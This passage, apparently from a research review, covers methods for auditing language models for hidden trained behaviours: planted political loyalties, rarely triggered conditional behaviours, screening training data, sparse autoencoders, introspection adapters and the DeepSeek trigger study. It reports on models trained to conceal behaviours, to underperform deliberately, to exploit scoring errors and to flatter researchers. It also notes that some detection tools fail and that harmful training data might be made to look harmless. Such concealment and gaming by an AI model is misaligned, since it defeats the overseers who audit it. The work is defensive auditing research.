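They also planted biases in a model, and the procedure detected 85% of the secret ones. But they chose the planted biases from concepts that the procedure had already proposed, so this test shows how well the later steps work and gives little evidence about how well the procedure searches for hypotheses.

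The procedure changes one concept at a time, so it finds a behaviour that requires two conditions only if one of them is already common in the inputs. Suppose a behaviour appears 70% of the time when A and B are both present and never otherwise. If B is present in 5% of 1,600 applications, adding A to all 1,600 will produce about 56 flips, all in the same direction, which is easy to detect. If B is present in only one application in 1,000, adding A will produce about one flip.

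The main obstacle to testing pairs of concepts is the number of tests. At the top of the study's usual range, 190 concepts form 17,955 pairs, so testing every pair takes 94 times as many tests as testing each concept alone. Correcting for multiple tests has a smaller effect: each test needs about 2.6 times as many inputs as a single uncorrected test when testing the 190 concepts, and about 3.9 times as many when testing all the pairs.

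### Checking the training data

Someone with access to the training data can look for the cause of a behaviour without guessing its activation condition. Lamerton and Roger trained three more versions of their 7B model on datasets in which a smaller share of the data taught the loyalty. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each training set were, without telling it what to look for.

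| Share of data that taught the loyalty | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, from the loyalty data |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

By comparison, when auditors questioned these three models and already knew the politician's identity, they detected the loyalty in at most one of 150 attempts per model.

If the loyalty data were rarer, a check of the data would produce many more false alarms for each loyalty conversation it caught. Each sample of 100 contained two harmless conversations with the highest rating, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The check caught between a third and a half of the loyalty conversations expected in each sample. If such conversations made up 0.1% of the data, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, and at the same rates the check would flag about four of them along with 200 harmless ones. A person could still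 read all the flagged conversations, but would have to recognise the pattern. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker might design training data that looks harmless.

Access to training data appeared to decide the outcome of an auditing exercise in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The company trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the system that scores answers during training. For example, the model had learned that recipes score better if they include chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. Four teams tried to explain the model's odd behaviour. The three with access to the training data traced it to these supposed errors, and the one without access failed. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that in a real case the problem may not be traceable to a small part of the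 data.

### Measuring what happens inside the model

Internal measurements require access to the model itself rather than its training data. The fastest team in Anthropic's exercise used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. One researcher found the key training documents in 90 minutes by looking for parts that responded to text about AI systems with concerning behaviour. However, Anthropic later found that an ordinary text search of the training data with the same phrase worked just as well.

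The internal method did better when the auditor started from the strange behaviour. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe returned only recipes. While the model wrote such a recipe, its internal activity included parts related to the scoring errors. Switching these parts on and off changed whether the model added chocolate, which showed that they helped cause the behaviour.

In *AuditBench*, internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models that were hardest to get a confession from. The tools helped most when they suggested a topic. For example, one model was critical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one group of tests, ordinary conversation revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, and a tool that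 describes internal activity in words raised it to 14. Generating varied prompts, which requires no internal access, revealed it in 15. None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used internal access differently. They used hundreds of models made with known behaviours to train a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe what it has learned. With this addition, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs on *AuditBench*. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that generates text outside the chat format, so the improvement may be small.

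The addition also makes models describe behaviours they do not have. Two models trained to hide their abilities mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their descriptions, but models with other hidden behaviours also mentioned it in 15.8% of theirs. Each description is therefore a hypothesis that the auditor still has to test, for example with a swap.

### From trained behaviours to unplanned ones

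Most of these results come from models that researchers trained to have one specific behaviour. Such training may leave stronger traces than ordinary development does. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 specially trained models with the models they came from. Differences in internal activity revealed the purpose of the training, even when the models were processing unrelated text. According to the study, ordinary training on varied data would leave much weaker and more scattered signals. Internal tools are therefore probably worse at detecting dispositions that develop unplanned than their success rates on specially trained models suggest.

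Shenoy and colleagues ran a test closer to the unplanned case. They used two models with hidden behaviours as starting points, so each behaviour was already present before they trained the addition. The models then described the behaviour in only 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour came later.

Unplanned dispositions could also be easier to find in some ways. Researchers trained the models in these studies to keep their behaviour secret, and Lamerton and Roger made the loyalty unusually narrow. A disposition that nobody designed may appear under a broader range of conditions, as in their less selective model. Auditors therefore cannot treat the detection rates from these studies as an upper or a lower limit for unplanned dispositions. The sample-size calculations still apply, because they depend only on how often the behaviour appears in each setting.

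CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a probably unintended conditional behaviour in a released model, DeepSeek-R1. The security company gave the model 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about who the code was for. Without these details, 19% of the answers had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on political content may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative traits, and that this association carried over to programming.

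CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details, and Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that it picked an extreme result to report. The numbers give this some support. Each combination had 250 answers. If the answers were independent, the difference between 19% and 27.2% would have a p-value of about 0.03, and chance alone would produce three or four differences at least that large among 120 comparisons with the baseline. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong made code significantly less secure, but does not give an overall figure for each. Its result on refusals is much clearer, as DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied.

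CrowdStrike started with a hypothesis, and acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate in a Chinese model. The published figures still do not show whether the increase in insecure code requires both Tibet and an industrial control system in the prompt. Determining this would require the rates for prompts that mention Tibet without an industrial control system, and for prompts that mention an industrial control system somewhere else.
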